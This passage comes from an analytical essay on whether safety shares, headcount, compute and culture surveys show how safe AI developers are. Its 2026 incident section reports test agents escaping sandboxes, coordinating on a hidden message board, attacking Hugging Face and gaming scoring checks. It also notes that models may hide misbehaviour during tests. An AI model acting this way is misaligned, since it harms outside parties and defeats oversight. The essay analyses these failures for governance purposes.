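where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose that five models finish a safety test in the same order as they rank on capability, except that the top two swap places. The sum of the squared differences is 2, so *ρ* is 0.9, and the test adds little to what their capability scores already showed. If the models finish third, fifth, first, fourth and second, the sum is 26 and *ρ* is −0.3. This second test measures something that does not simply improve as models do.

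Ren and colleagues want anyone who introduces a safety test to report how closely its scores correlate with general capability. They also want safety research to focus on problems that general progress does not solve, especially those that get worse as models grow. A high correlation suggests that the developer would probably have reduced the problem anyway while building a better model, which is a good reason not to count all the work as extra effort on safety. The problem may still be important, since a model that misunderstands instructions can do damage whatever the cause.

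More recently, Chan and colleagues have pointed to another difficulty with judging safety research by its effects. Models may hide misbehaviour, so it can be hard to tell whether safety is improving. A method that raises a safety score without raising capability might therefore have taught the model only to behave well during tests.

### Are trends good enough?

Someone who still wants figures can reply that a board usually needs to know only whether the safety share is rising or falling, not its true value. If a company counts the same way every year, a rule that is too generous will overstate the share every year, and most of the error will cancel out when the years are compared.

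A company can tag each project as safety, capability or both, and publish the share in each category. The table shows a hypothetical company's research in one year and two ways it might change by the next.

| | Safety only | Both | Capability only | Possible safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10% | 15% | 75% | 10–25% |
| Year 2, version A | 12% | 20% | 68% | 12–32% |
| Year 2, version B | 8% | 30% | 62% | 8–38% |

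The lower end of each range leaves out all the mixed work, and the upper end counts all of it. Counting a fraction *f* of it gives a safety share of 10 + 15*f* percent in the first year. In version A the share becomes 12 + 20*f* percent, which is higher for any value of *f*, so people who disagree about how much mixed work to count can still agree that the share has risen.

Version B becomes 8 + 30*f*, which is higher than in the first year only if *f* is more than about 13 percent. Someone who regards the mixed projects as product development labeled as safety would conclude that safety work had declined. The company could advertise the rise from 25 to 38 percent, but a board that saw all three tags would notice that the work with no commercial purpose had shrunk.

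Double tagging therefore makes some trends usable and shows which ones depend on judgment. It works less well if staff learn to write project descriptions that get tagged as safety. To check for this, the company could ask two people outside the research teams to tag the same sample of 100 projects independently. Suppose they both tag the same eight projects as at least partly safety, and each tags four others that the other does not. They agree on 92 of the 100 projects, but on only eight of the 16 that at least one of them tagged as safety. The second figure is more useful because most capability projects are easy to recognise, which raises the overall agreement rate.

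The meaning of the tags can also change. Training on human feedback began as safety research and became a normal part of making a chatbot. A company that stops counting it as safety work should recalculate the previous year's figure under the new rule, so that readers can tell a change in definition from a change in effort.

Two companies can each classify their work consistently and still not be comparable. A developer that tags all security work as safety will appear to do more safety work than one that tags none of it. A board tracking only its own company can accept this, but a regulator who wants to set a minimum safety share for an industry needs every company to use the same classification rule and someone to enforce it.

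### When AI agents do the research

Headcount worked tolerably well as a measure while people did nearly all the research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google say AI writes at least 75 percent of their new code. In August 2026 Anthropic rated Claude as leading 26 percent of the company's research and development work, meaning that it did most of a task from a general request while a person supervised. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of the work.

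A team of ten that directs thousands of AI agents may produce more than a team of 100 that uses none, so equal numbers of staff no longer imply similar amounts of work. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI could speed up safety research less than capability research, because progress on safety is harder to measure. For example, an agent can quickly check whether a program runs faster, but it may be unable to tell whether a model has become more honest.

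In the company with 90 safety researchers and 510 others, suppose AI makes the safety researchers one and a half times as productive and the others three times as productive. The safety teams then do the work of 135 unaided people, and the others do the work of 1,530. Safety's share of the output falls to about 8 percent, but a board that tracked only headcount would see no change because safety researchers are still 15 percent of the staff.

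The opposite could happen too. In the one week for which Anthropic has published figures, safety's share of compute was about twice as high for AI-conducted research as for the company's research overall. One week is too short to establish a trend, and compute does not measure how useful the research was.

Chan and colleagues propose several measurements that could supplement headcount. One is the capital share, meaning the percentage of research spending that goes on compute. A rising capital share suggests that machines are replacing some human work, and it also tells a board how much weight to give the staff figures. Suppose that safety always gets 15 percent of a company's spending on researchers and 4 percent of its spending on research compute. If compute is 70 percent of the research budget, safety's share of all research spending is

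0.3 × 15% + 0.7 × 4% = 7.3%

If compute grows to 90 percent of the budget, the same calculation gives

0.1 × 15% + 0.9 × 4% = 5.1%

Safety's share of research spending has fallen by almost a third, although its shares of researchers and compute have stayed the same. As research is automated, a company can keep a promise about safety staff even though that promise covers less and less of its research.

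Researchers' time is another useful measure. Software could record how many hours people spend on different activities, including checking agents' work, though companies would have to protect employees' privacy. Surveys could ask safety teams and the teams that train models how much AI speeds up their work. Self-reported gains are unreliable, but if safety teams consistently reported smaller gains, that would be a sign to the board that safety research was falling behind. Companies could get an earlier warning by comparing how well models perform on safety research tasks and on capability research tasks, but someone would first have to build enough good tests of safety research.

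Counting agents would be a poor substitute for counting people. A company can start 1,000 more agents in an afternoon, and they may all repeat the same failed experiment. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a better unit, the contribution, though they propose it for auditing whether people understand research that AI has helped produce. They define a contribution by its purpose and what it changes, however many agents worked on it. Examples include a completed experiment or a new training method. A developer could tag contributions as safety, capability or both, and report how much compute and human time each one used. Small and large contributions would still need different weights.

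Their proposed audits would also test whether staff understand the work they are responsible for, which no resource figure can show. Auditors would choose a contribution and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. Someone who approves safety research from dozens of agents counts as one safety researcher whether or not she understands any of it. Bodkin and colleagues quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who has written that he now barely looks at raw code. If safety staff work this way, a company could double its reported safety output while fewer of its people knew whether the results were sound.

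## Does a larger safety share make a developer safer?

People who want a fixed safety share expect a larger share to reduce the risk of serious harm. They could mean that, of two developers with similar models, customers and budgets, the one that gives more of its resources to safety is less likely to cause a disaster. They could also mean that a single developer would become less dangerous if it raised its share from 5 to 10 percent and changed nothing else.

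If developers that spend a larger share on safety tend to be safer, an investor could use that share to choose between them even if the spending itself did nothing, because a large share might simply be a sign of a careful company. A board or legislature that wants to set a minimum needs to know whether the spending itself helps make a company safer, because otherwise forcing a careless company to spend like a careful one won't help.

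### A share is not an amount

Ranking developers by the share of their budget spent on safety can put them in the wrong order. Suppose adequate safeguards for a certain kind of model cost 40 units a year. A developer with a budget of 1,000 units that gives 5 percent to safety has 50 units, which is enough to pay for them. A developer with a budget of 100 units that gives 20 percent has 20 units, half of what it needs.

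The larger developer's systems may also need more protection, because it trains more capable models or runs more agents. If its safeguards cost 80 units, its 50 units are not enough and both developers fall short. If the smaller developer's models are also so limited that 15 units would make them safe, only the smaller developer has adequate resources. In all of these cases, the safety share is 5 percent for the larger developer and 20 percent for the smaller one.

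A constant share can also become inadequate over time. In the table, the larger developer's budget doubles every year while the cost of adequate safeguards triples.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total budget | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Safety resources at 5% | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| Cost of adequate safeguards | 40 | 120 | 360 |
| Share needed | 4% | 6% | 9% |

The developer keeps its promise every year and its safety resources quadruple, but they are too small from the second year on. Nobody knows the real growth rates. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says the company will need to improve its preparedness "quickly and dramatically" as AI becomes more capable, which suggests that the need is unlikely to stay constant.

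So even in theory, the share alone can't show whether a developer is safer. It might still be a useful rough guide if companies that spend more on safety usually have fewer accidents. No industry offers a clean test of this, but three pieces of evidence come fairly close.

### Budget cuts at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at the oil company BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, concluded two years later that cost-cutting, first by the former owner Amoco in the 1990s and then by BP, had left the refinery "vulnerable to a catastrophe". Shortly after BP acquired the refinery in 1999, BP's chief executive ordered a 25 percent cut in fixed spending across its refineries.

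EHS Today's *Anatomy of a Tragedy* reports that the cuts reduced the number of operators, the training budget and the training staff, and made it harder to keep equipment in good condition. Cost also stopped attempts to replace a 1950s drum that released flammable liquid and vapor straight into the air. In late 2004, BP's refinery executives issued a "challenge" to cut the budget by another 25 percent the following year. The refinery had three fatal accidents in the year before the explosion, according to the NZ Herald.

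BP disputed the Board's account of the role money played. A company spokesman told EHS Today that BP's own investigation had not identified funding and budget decisions as root causes. BP faced lawsuits and so had an interest in that conclusion, but the two findings are at least partly compatible. An investigation into the last mistakes before an explosion will find different causes from an investigation into why the refinery had so few people to catch them.

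The Board's investigation is strong because it traced the effects of the cuts step by step, from the order to the thinner staffing and the old drum. It cannot show how likely the explosion would have been with a full budget. The 1999 order also covered BP's other refineries, so a proper test would compare all of them rather than start from the one that exploded.

A shortage of money was only one of the refinery's problems. All 15 people who died were in or near trailers, the closest of which stood 121 feet from the drum. Moving the trailers would presumably have cost far less than replacing the drum. According to *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* (Dittrick, 2007), BP's own audits and investigations had already identified many of the safety problems that led to the accident. BP had spent money on finding these problems but did not fix them.

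Texas City is often cited as a warning about cutting safety budgets, but it is also a warning about relying on safety's share of spending. If maintenance and training take $20 of every $100 in fixed spending, and a company cuts everything by a quarter, they take $15 of $75, which is still 20 percent. A director who watched only the safety share could have missed an across-the-board cut like this, because the figure would not have changed.

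### Airline profits and accidents

In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) studied 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 to see whether an airline had more accidents after a less profitable year. The idea is that an airline short of money may postpone maintenance, shorten training or keep older planes.

Rose modeled the expected number of accidents as

accidents = *D* × e^(*a* − 0.97*m* + …)

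where *D* is the number of departures in thousands, *a* is a constant and *m* is the previous year's operating margin, meaning profit before interest and tax as a fraction of revenue. The remaining terms allow for things like the average length of flights and the harsher conditions in Alaska. When the margin rises by 7.6 percentage points, a typical amount of variation in the data, the expected accident rate falls by about 7 percent. For an average airline in the 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

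The effect is modest, and the basic estimate is only 1.8 times its standard error, slightly below the usual threshold for statistical significance. But the estimate becomes larger and more precise when Rose compares each airline only with itself in other years. This matters for causation because the comparison removes lasting differences between airlines. If good managers simply made more money and also had fewer accidents, the link should have weakened.

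The effect also seems to depend on an airline's size. The same rise in margin is associated with roughly 14 to 19 percent fewer accidents at small airlines but has no clear effect at the six largest, although the data are too noisy to rule out an equal effect at every size. Rose suggests that large airlines may be able to borrow more easily, or that regulators may watch them more closely. The leading AI developers resemble the large airlines in their access to money but are less regulated, so it isn't clear which result would apply to them.

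The main limitation is that Rose did not measure safety spending. There was too little data on what airlines spent on maintenance, staff and equipment, so Rose linked profits to accidents and had to infer what happened in between. A later study by Madsen complicates that inference. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*, Madsen examined 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that they were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. If accidents depended only on having enough money, the airlines in the worst financial trouble should have been the most dangerous. One possible explanation is that managers are most tempted to cut spending when a small saving would let them reach a financial target.

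### Banks with powerful risk officers

The third study is about the people whose job is to manage risk. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, later published in the *Journal of Finance*, scored 72 large American banking companies on the strength of their risk management. The score combines six facts about each bank:

- whether it had a chief risk officer;
- whether that person was an executive officer;
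- whether he or she was among the five best-paid executives;
- how his or her pay compared with the chief executive's;
- whether an independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in finance;
- whether that committee met more often than average.

None of the six is a budget or a headcount. A bank could score highly with a small risk department, as long as the department's head was senior and the board paid attention.

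Ellul and Yerramilli measured how risky a bank was by the average fall in its share price on its worst 5 percent of trading days in a year, about a dozen days. The average was 4.7 percent. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher before the financial crisis had about 11 percent smaller falls on such days in 2007 and 2008. From 1995 to 2010, the difference was between 5 and 13 percent, depending on the method. The 13 percent figure comes from comparing each bank with itself over time, so permanent differences in how cautious the banks were can't explain it.

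A temporary shock could explain why banks with stronger risk controls take less risk. After a scare, a bank may promote its risk officer and sell its riskiest assets in the same month, and the promotion would then seem to have reduced the risk. Ellul and Yerramilli ran further tests and concluded that such shocks could not explain the whole result, but they also say that the two explanations are very hard to separate.

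If the result is causal, it is a reason to ask how much power the head of safety has before asking how much money safety gets. Kahn's account of OpenAI's Superalignment team is consistent with this. Most of his sources thought the team's access to chips got worse when its only influential leader lost his position. If they were right, the team's resources depended on one person's standing, and a director who looked only at resources would have noticed the problem late.

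The evidence makes it plausible that severe financial pressure can make a company more dangerous and that people who manage risk need power. But none of it measures a safety share, and it can't show whether an AI developer that raised that share from 5 to 10 percent would become safer.

### What went wrong in 2026

In the best-documented accident at an AI developer, agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Each agent was supposed to solve hacking exercises alone in its own sandbox. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report describe how the agents got out and how the company missed several chances to stop them.

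During training in May, agents began leaving notes for one another in a service that was meant only to provide them with software. Some also used it to reach the internet. An internal team saw both behaviors late that month. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. According to OpenAI's technical report, the staff on call traced it to the hacking test and the agents' improvised message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the run.

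A week later the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, closed the routes it knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July. The leaders in charge of the response still did not understand that the agents had been working together. By the next day the agents had a new message board and had regained internet access, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July, about eight weeks after its staff first saw the notes.

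*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is an outside account by three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, who spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Greenblatt says about 1,200 agents used the message board, and reports that the agents found a way to cheat on every exercise within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept the cheat. OpenAI says this was pointless because its own version of the scoring system did not include the check the agents were trying to pass.

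Anthropic's incidents had different causes. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that in three cases, Claude models got into real computer systems because someone had misconfigured a test environment run by another company. In a fourth, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave a model internet access during a test, and the model took unauthorized actions online. A better sandbox would have helped in the first three cases, but the failure in the fourth was the model's behavior.

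Would a larger safety share have prevented any of this? The table sorts the main causes by what was missing.

| What went wrong | What was missing | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's monitors did not cover the hacking tests | Resources in the right place | Extending monitors the company already used elsewhere |
| OpenAI let the run continue after the June alert | Good practice | A clear rule about when to stop |
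| Agents found unknown flaws in OpenAI's software service | Possibly resources | More security testing beforehand |
| OpenAI's training sometimes rewarded cheating | Knowledge | Research, with no guarantee of success |
| A contractor's test environment was open to the internet | Good practice | Checking it before Anthropic's models went in |

The first row is the most important for a board. Before the incident, OpenAI was already using models to read its agents' written reasoning in many training runs and in most of its internal coding work, but not in these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be slightly optimistic, since the company had improved its monitors with the benefit of hindsight. But the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, so even a mediocre monitor would have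 had plenty of evidence.

This looks mainly like a failure to use the resources the company had, though a shortage may also have contributed. Monitoring uses chips, and a team that is short of them has a reason to leave some runs unmonitored. After the incident, OpenAI put "significantly more" compute into monitoring and moved staff to security, safety and alignment, which suggests it thought it had too little before. OpenAI gives no figure for the increase, so outsiders can't tell how large the gap was relative to the safety budget.

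The failures of practice are easier to judge. A company with twice as many safety staff could still have had the same on-call adviser making the same decision on 27 June. OpenAI has since told staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule requires little beyond interrupting some runs, and it might have stopped the test two weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face.

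Money may help least with the problem in the fourth row. OpenAI found that cheating had become more common during training, and that in at least one case the training had rewarded it. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports that researchers think better security will not be enough to prevent such incidents as agents become more capable. A company could buy stronger sandboxes every year and still be training models that try to escape them. More research might solve this, but a company can't order research results the way it orders another monitor.

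METR wants independent investigators to look into causes like these. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, they would search the training data to see how often similar behavior had occurred, and might repeat the training with some of the data removed to see whether the behavior disappeared. This would be much stronger evidence about causes than a comparison of budgets, but repeating the training would be expensive.

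### Why nobody can just compare developers

Even with perfect figures, there are too few leading developers to learn much from the simpler method of checking whether those with larger safety shares have fewer incidents. If there were four, chance alone would rank them perfectly, from the largest share and fewest incidents to the smallest share and most incidents, one time in 24. If two neighbors in that ranking swapped places, chance would produce a result at least that good one time in six, so the result would be almost no evidence of a link between safety share and incidents.

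Rose had 726 yearly observations of airlines and about 980 accidents. When she split the data into an earlier and a later period, the results were too uncertain to support a conclusion, and she suspects that earlier researchers found no link between profits and accidents because their samples were too small. A similar study of AI developers would have far less data, because there are only a few developers with a few known incidents each.

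Published incident counts are also imperfect because they depend on how many incidents a developer finds and reports. Suppose one developer has ten incidents in a year and, thanks to good monitoring, finds and publishes eight. Another has 20 but finds and publishes only four. The second looks twice as safe even though it had twice as many incidents. Since monitoring is safety work, a developer with a larger safety share could easily report more incidents. Rose noticed the same problem with minor airline incidents, which careful airlines may report more fully. Among the largest airlines, higher profits were associated with more incident reports.

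Companies also differ in what they disclose about each incident. OpenAI has published a detailed timeline and let outsiders examine its agents' behavior, but the outside investigation covered only 26 June to 13 July, a period that began a month after OpenAI's staff first saw the message board. One reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* complained of "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted the kind of access that American air accident investigators get. By early September Anthropic was still planning a similar review with METR, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

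The timing of staffing changes can also mislead. Anthropic and OpenAI both moved people to safety or security after their incidents. Someone comparing companies at the end of 2026 might find that those with the worst year had added the most safety staff, and wrongly conclude that safety staff cause accidents. Rose used the previous year's profits to avoid this kind of mistake. AI developers have almost no data from earlier years, and they differ in what they count as safety work.

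### What extra resources may fail to buy

If a developer with plenty of money doubles its safety share, how much safer it becomes depends on what it was already doing. Suppose a system starts with 80 flaws and each team of testers finds half of those that remain. The first team finds 40, the second 20, the third 10 and the fourth 5. The fourth team costs as much as the first but finds only an eighth as many flaws. It may still be worth paying for, since one of those five flaws could be the one that matters most, but a developer shouldn't expect each extra team to add as much safety as the one before.

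Resources also do little good if they go to the parts that are already strong. For example, a sandbox might have ten possible exits, nine with a 99.9 percent chance each of holding and one with a 50 percent chance. The chance that all ten hold is just under 50 percent. Making the nine strong exits perfect raises it to exactly 50 percent, while improving only the tenth to 95 percent raises it to about 94 percent. OpenAI warns in its technical report that agents may find and exploit a single misconfiguration in an otherwise perfect environment, and recommends several independent controls so that one mistake is not enough to defeat containment.

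Some safety work lets a company do more dangerous things sooner. Suppose a new safeguard cuts harmful answers from ten to four per million conversations, and the company therefore feels able to increase conversations from 100 million to 300 million. Harmful answers then rise from 1,000 to 1,200. This may be a good decision, because customers benefit from the other conversations, but it does not reduce the total harm. OpenAI's repairs in early July had a similar effect, making the software service safer but also allowing the hacking tests to restart.

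### When the share becomes a target

This assumes that a company tries to make its systems safer and reports the share honestly as a by-product. Once a board or regulator rewards a higher share, managers have a reason to raise it in whatever way is easiest. They can relabel existing work as safety work or shrink the total the share is measured against. For example, a company that uses 10 of its 100 units of compute for safety could hand 20 units of capability work to a partner. Its share would rise from 10 to 12.5 percent without any new safety work or any overall reduction in capability work.

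An indicator can quickly lose its meaning, as the title of chief risk officer did at banks. In 1994, 40 percent of the banks that Ellul and Yerramilli studied had a chief risk officer. By 2008 all of them did, including those about to lose enormous sums, so the title no longer distinguished one bank from another. Ellul and Yerramilli took seriously the possibility that some banks appointed risk managers only to satisfy their supervisors and gave them no real power.

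A target can also direct well-intentioned effort to the wrong work. The Arizona Daily Star reports that the Chemical Safety Board found, at Texas City, that companies had many safeguards for individual workers but lacked sound ways to measure the safety of the industrial process. Convenience Store News' *BP, OSHA Get 'F' in Government's Final Report* quotes the Board's criticism of OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, which focused its inspections on sites with high injury rates and so paid less attention to rare catastrophes. An AI developer with a safety target might similarly favor work that is easy to count, such as blocking rude answers, and leave its test environments to staff who happen to have time.

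### A sudden fall is still a warning

Supporters of measuring resources can reasonably reply that having too few people and chips can make a developer unsafe, even though having enough doesn't make it safe. If adequate safeguards require 40 units of resources and the company has 20, a director can tell that something is wrong without knowing whether resources correlate with safety across companies. Low figures can therefore be more informative than high ones.

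Sharp falls in safety resources are also worth questioning. The number of operators and the training budget at Texas City fell before the explosion, and someone tracking them could have asked why. The figures would have to include amounts as well as shares, because cutting everything by the same proportion leaves the safety share unchanged. They should also be broken down by job, since a company might hire 20 alignment researchers in the same month that it loses half of the people who monitor its agents, and the total would look healthy.

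Safety resources are easier to judge alongside the workload. Suppose 25 people review 500 alerts a week, or 20 each. If the team shrinks to 15 and the alerts rise to 600, each person has to review 40. Staff has fallen by 40 percent, but the workload per person has doubled, and the change in workload is a better guide to how many alerts will get a careful look.

Some reductions in safety resources will be harmless, since a better monitor may produce fewer false alerts, or software may do work that used to take ten people. A rule against all cuts would keep people on work that no longer needs them. A board can instead ask management to show, before a large cut takes effect, what the work was, who or what will do it now and how anyone would notice if it stopped getting done. Process Engineering's *Cost cutting BP bosses blamed for Texas City disaster* (2007) reports that BP's executives made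 major cuts without assessing the effect on safety at Texas City, an omission that a director would have discovered by asking for the assessment.

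## Do culture surveys and self-assessments detect danger?

Refinery operators can often tell that a crew has become too small long before a director could see it in a budget. A safety climate survey is meant to give the board this knowledge in time to act. That works only if low scores tend to come before accidents and the people who know about a danger are willing to report it in a questionnaire.

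### Climate scores and injuries

Most of the evidence on whether culture surveys detect danger concerns injuries at work. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley and colleagues, 2009) combined the results of earlier studies to compare possible influences on safety, including personal ones, such as knowledge and motivation, and workplace ones, such as safety climate. Knowledge and motivation were most closely linked to how safely people behaved, but the group's safety climate had the strongest link with accidents and injuries. *How is safety climate formed* (He, 2019) reports that several such analyses have found safety climate to be a robust predictor of safety outcomes.

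Christian and colleagues distinguished the climate of a group, meaning the view its members share, from what one person thinks. Part of the group's advantage may be statistical. One person's answer reflects her mood, her job and the way she read the question, and these differences tend to cancel out in an average. If *p* is the part of the variation in answers that comes from real differences between teams, the reliability of an average of *k* people is

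*R* = *kp* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*p*)

If *p* is 0.2, a single answer has a reliability of 0.2, but the average of a team of 20 has a reliability of 0.83. Suppose the true correlation between a team's climate and its injuries is −0.3. We would observe a correlation of about −0.13 using one person's answer and −0.27 using the team's average, because the observed correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of the reliability, *R*. This is another reason to report results by team.

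Even a real correlation may be too weak to support a judgement about one team. If scores and injuries both follow a bell curve, the chance that the lower-scoring of two randomly chosen teams also has more injuries is

1/2 + arcsin(|*r*|) / π

where *r* is the (negative) correlation. For a correlation of −0.3 this is about 60 percent, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. A company with hundreds of teams could use that to decide where to send its inspectors first, but it would be unfair to tell a manager that her team was dangerous on the strength of it.

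The questionnaire also has to be good. *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship* criticizes most earlier studies for never comparing their questionnaires with accident rates or any other measure of safety. They relied instead on differences between groups, such as older and younger workers. Such differences show that a questionnaire measures something, but a questionnaire unrelated to safety might also produce them.

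An AI developer that writes new survey questions about opposing a release would start with no evidence that the answers detect danger. It could compare each team's score with the near misses that independent reviewers later find in the team's work. But if the true correlation were −0.3 and the company had 25 teams, it would have less than a one-in-three chance of getting a statistically significant result. It would need about 85 teams for an 80 percent chance. Developers would learn faster if several asked the same questions and pooled the results.

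### Which came first?

After a serious injury, people who work nearby may decide that their managers care less about safety than they had claimed. A survey the following month may then show a low score that resulted from the injury. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, 2010) found that injuries predicted an organisation's safety climate better than its climate predicted injuries.

A climate survey is partly a lagging indicator. If OpenAI had surveyed its staff in August 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, low scores might only have reflected an attack the directors already knew about. A survey in June could have been much more useful. By then, some staff had seen agents leaving notes for one another, and their answers might have shown whether they thought anyone was dealing with it.

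A board can allow for this by comparing the scores with a list of known incidents. A team that scores badly after an accident may be reacting to it. If a team scores badly and has no recorded accident, either its members are unhappy for reasons unrelated to safety or they know about something missing from the list. A cautious director might visit the second team sooner, because investigators are already working with the first.

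Some questionnaires make the link between survey scores and accidents look stronger than it is. Staff who have just seen a colleague hurt will naturally agree that "people here often get injured", so the score on a survey that includes this statement partly reflects the same injuries it is being compared with.

Injury records are also unreliable. Beus cites a 2009 US government audit which suggested that workers fail to report up to two thirds of injuries and illnesses, partly because they fear discipline or the loss of incentives. This could bias the research in either direction. If frightened workers hide their injuries but answer the survey frankly, researchers will find low scores at sites that appear safe, and the link between scores and injuries will look weaker than it is. If the same workers also praise their managers in the survey, high scores will coincide with few recorded injuries,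 and the survey will appear accurate at sites where it has failed to detect danger.

### From cut hands to catastrophes

Cut hands and strained backs are common enough for researchers to count, but explosions are much rarer. A site can protect individual workers and still neglect the dangers of its industrial process, as happened at Texas City. Payne (2010), in *Leading and lagging*, therefore studied *process safety climate*, or how seriously a site takes those dangers, in the chemical industry.

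AI developers have a similar reason to measure the two separately. Engineers may feel free to report a bug that gives customers wrong answers, since fixing it helps the product, but think it hopeless to ask for a halt to a training run that has cost a hundred million dollars. A general question about whether managers welcome bad news would combine the two cases and probably produce a flattering average.

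A good survey would still miss many rare disasters. For example, a survey might flag the 200 worst-scoring teams in an industry that has 1,000 teams and one disaster a year on average. If each flagged team were three times as likely as each of the others to cause a disaster, the flagged teams would cause about 43 percent of disasters and the other 800 teams would cause 57 percent. In any one year, more than 99 percent of the flagged teams would cause no disaster.

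Closing 200 teams on this evidence would make little sense, but spending a day with each could well be worthwhile. The survey's value then depends mostly on what the visitors find and whether anyone acts on it.

### How a frightened company gets a good score

The Future of Life Institute includes "reporting culture" among the indicators in its index of AI developers. Best practice, as the institute describes it, includes at least one anonymised survey in which 70 percent or more of staff agree they can raise safety concerns without fear, and no credible case of retaliation in the past 24 months. The institute's evidence on nine companies, which runs to 3 June 2026, cites no survey of this kind.

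A company could pass the 70 percent test even if fewer than 70 percent of its employees feel free to raise concerns. If 600 of a developer's 1,000 employees feel free to do so, a survey that everyone answered honestly would give 60 percent.

| What the 400 frightened employees do | Staff who agree | Answers received | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answer honestly | 600 | 1,000 | 60% |
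| 100 of them say they are not afraid | 700 | 1,000 | 70% |
| 200 of them do not answer | 600 | 800 | 75% |
| 200 of them have already resigned | 600 | 800 | 75% |

The company passes in the last three cases even though it has not improved. In the last case, the score rose because managers drove out people who were afraid, and a board that saw only the percentage might praise those managers for the increase.

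A company can partly address this by publishing how many people did not answer. In the third case, the true figure must lie between 60 percent, if all 200 silent employees are afraid, and 80 percent, if none of them are. To account for resignations, someone outside the management chain could put the same question to people who left in the past year and compare their answers with those of current staff.

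Loyalty is harder to correct for than fear, because loyal employees may believe what they write. Many people join an AI developer because they think it is more responsible than its competitors, and many own shares in it. When a survey asks whether their leaders take safety seriously, they may sincerely defend the company against a critic they imagine reading the results. Loyalty distorts answers less when the survey asks about events, as in "Did you hold back a safety concern in the past six months?" That question has a factual answer, although a frightened person can still lie.

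A manager whose bonus depends on the score can raise it without threatening anyone. The week before the survey, she can remind her team how much the company has invested in safety and how disappointed everyone was by last year's result. A factory that pays a bonus for a month without injuries creates the same problem, because a worker who hurts his wrist on the 29th is under pressure not to report it.

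### When a company grades itself

Self-assessments are meant to go deeper than questionnaires, and they sometimes find the danger. Those at BP and Silicon Valley Bank did, but neither company fixed the problems it had found. A board therefore has good reason to ask for the findings of the previous self-assessment along with the new one. If the same serious finding appears in both, the company can detect the problem but has not dealt with it.

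AI developers have published little that resembles a full self-assessment of culture. The closest may be their answers to the Future of Life Institute's 2026 questionnaire, which included 16 questions about whistleblowing policies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai returned the questionnaire, but Z.ai skipped the whistleblowing questions.

The institute scored each company's policy out of ten on 29 points, such as whether people can report anonymously and how quickly they get a reply. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google DeepMind 5.6 and OpenAI 5.4. Unlike the other two, Google DeepMind has not published its policy, so its score rests largely on what the company told the institute. The institute says it cannot verify such claims and has to assume they are true.

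None of the nine companies scored any points for measuring whether its whistleblowing system works. The institute looked for measures such as the share of reports that are anonymous, how often retaliation occurs and how satisfied the people who reported were. It gives no points where it has no information, so some companies may collect these figures without publishing them. The institute names Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens among the large companies that release whistleblowing statistics every year, so it is possible to publish some of these figures.

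Statistics on how many people report concerns, and how many of them give their names, would be better evidence of culture than another description of a hotline. For example, if 50 people reported concerns and 45 gave their names, most of those who used the system evidently trusted it. If 45 stayed anonymous, the company would have to find out what they were afraid of. The total number of reports is harder to interpret because, like any count of incidents, it can rise either because there are more problems or because people are more willing to report them.

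### Ratings by outsiders

Investors and regulators without access to staff may turn to published ratings. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave eight of twelve companies 10 percent or less for risk culture. The chip maker NVIDIA scored highest, at 75 percent. In its safety framework, NVIDIA promises to embed "risk-aware practices" in the daily work of engineers, researchers and product managers, to interview engineering teams about early signs of risk, and to hold regular safety drills.

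These are good promises, and drills and interviews are closer to real habits than anything in most of the other documents. But the raters did not attend a drill or speak to an engineer. Anthropic received 50 percent on the same criterion for committing to regular information security training, which a company could run every year even if its staff were afraid to delay a launch.

The raters assessed only what the documents promise, and they warn that a company with strong habits and a thin document may score lower than one with weak habits and a detailed document. They also cite a broken promise by xAI, which said in its framework that it would share evaluation results and then released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them.

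Two sets of raters can disagree widely about the same company. The table compares three companies' scores for speak-up culture in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* with two results from the Future of Life Institute.

| Developer | Speak-up culture, from the safety framework | Protection of whistleblowers, from several sources | Governance and accountability grade |
|---|---|---|---|
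| Anthropic | 90% | 7 out of 10 | B |
| xAI | 75% | 1 out of 10 | F |
| OpenAI | 25% | 7 out of 10 | C |

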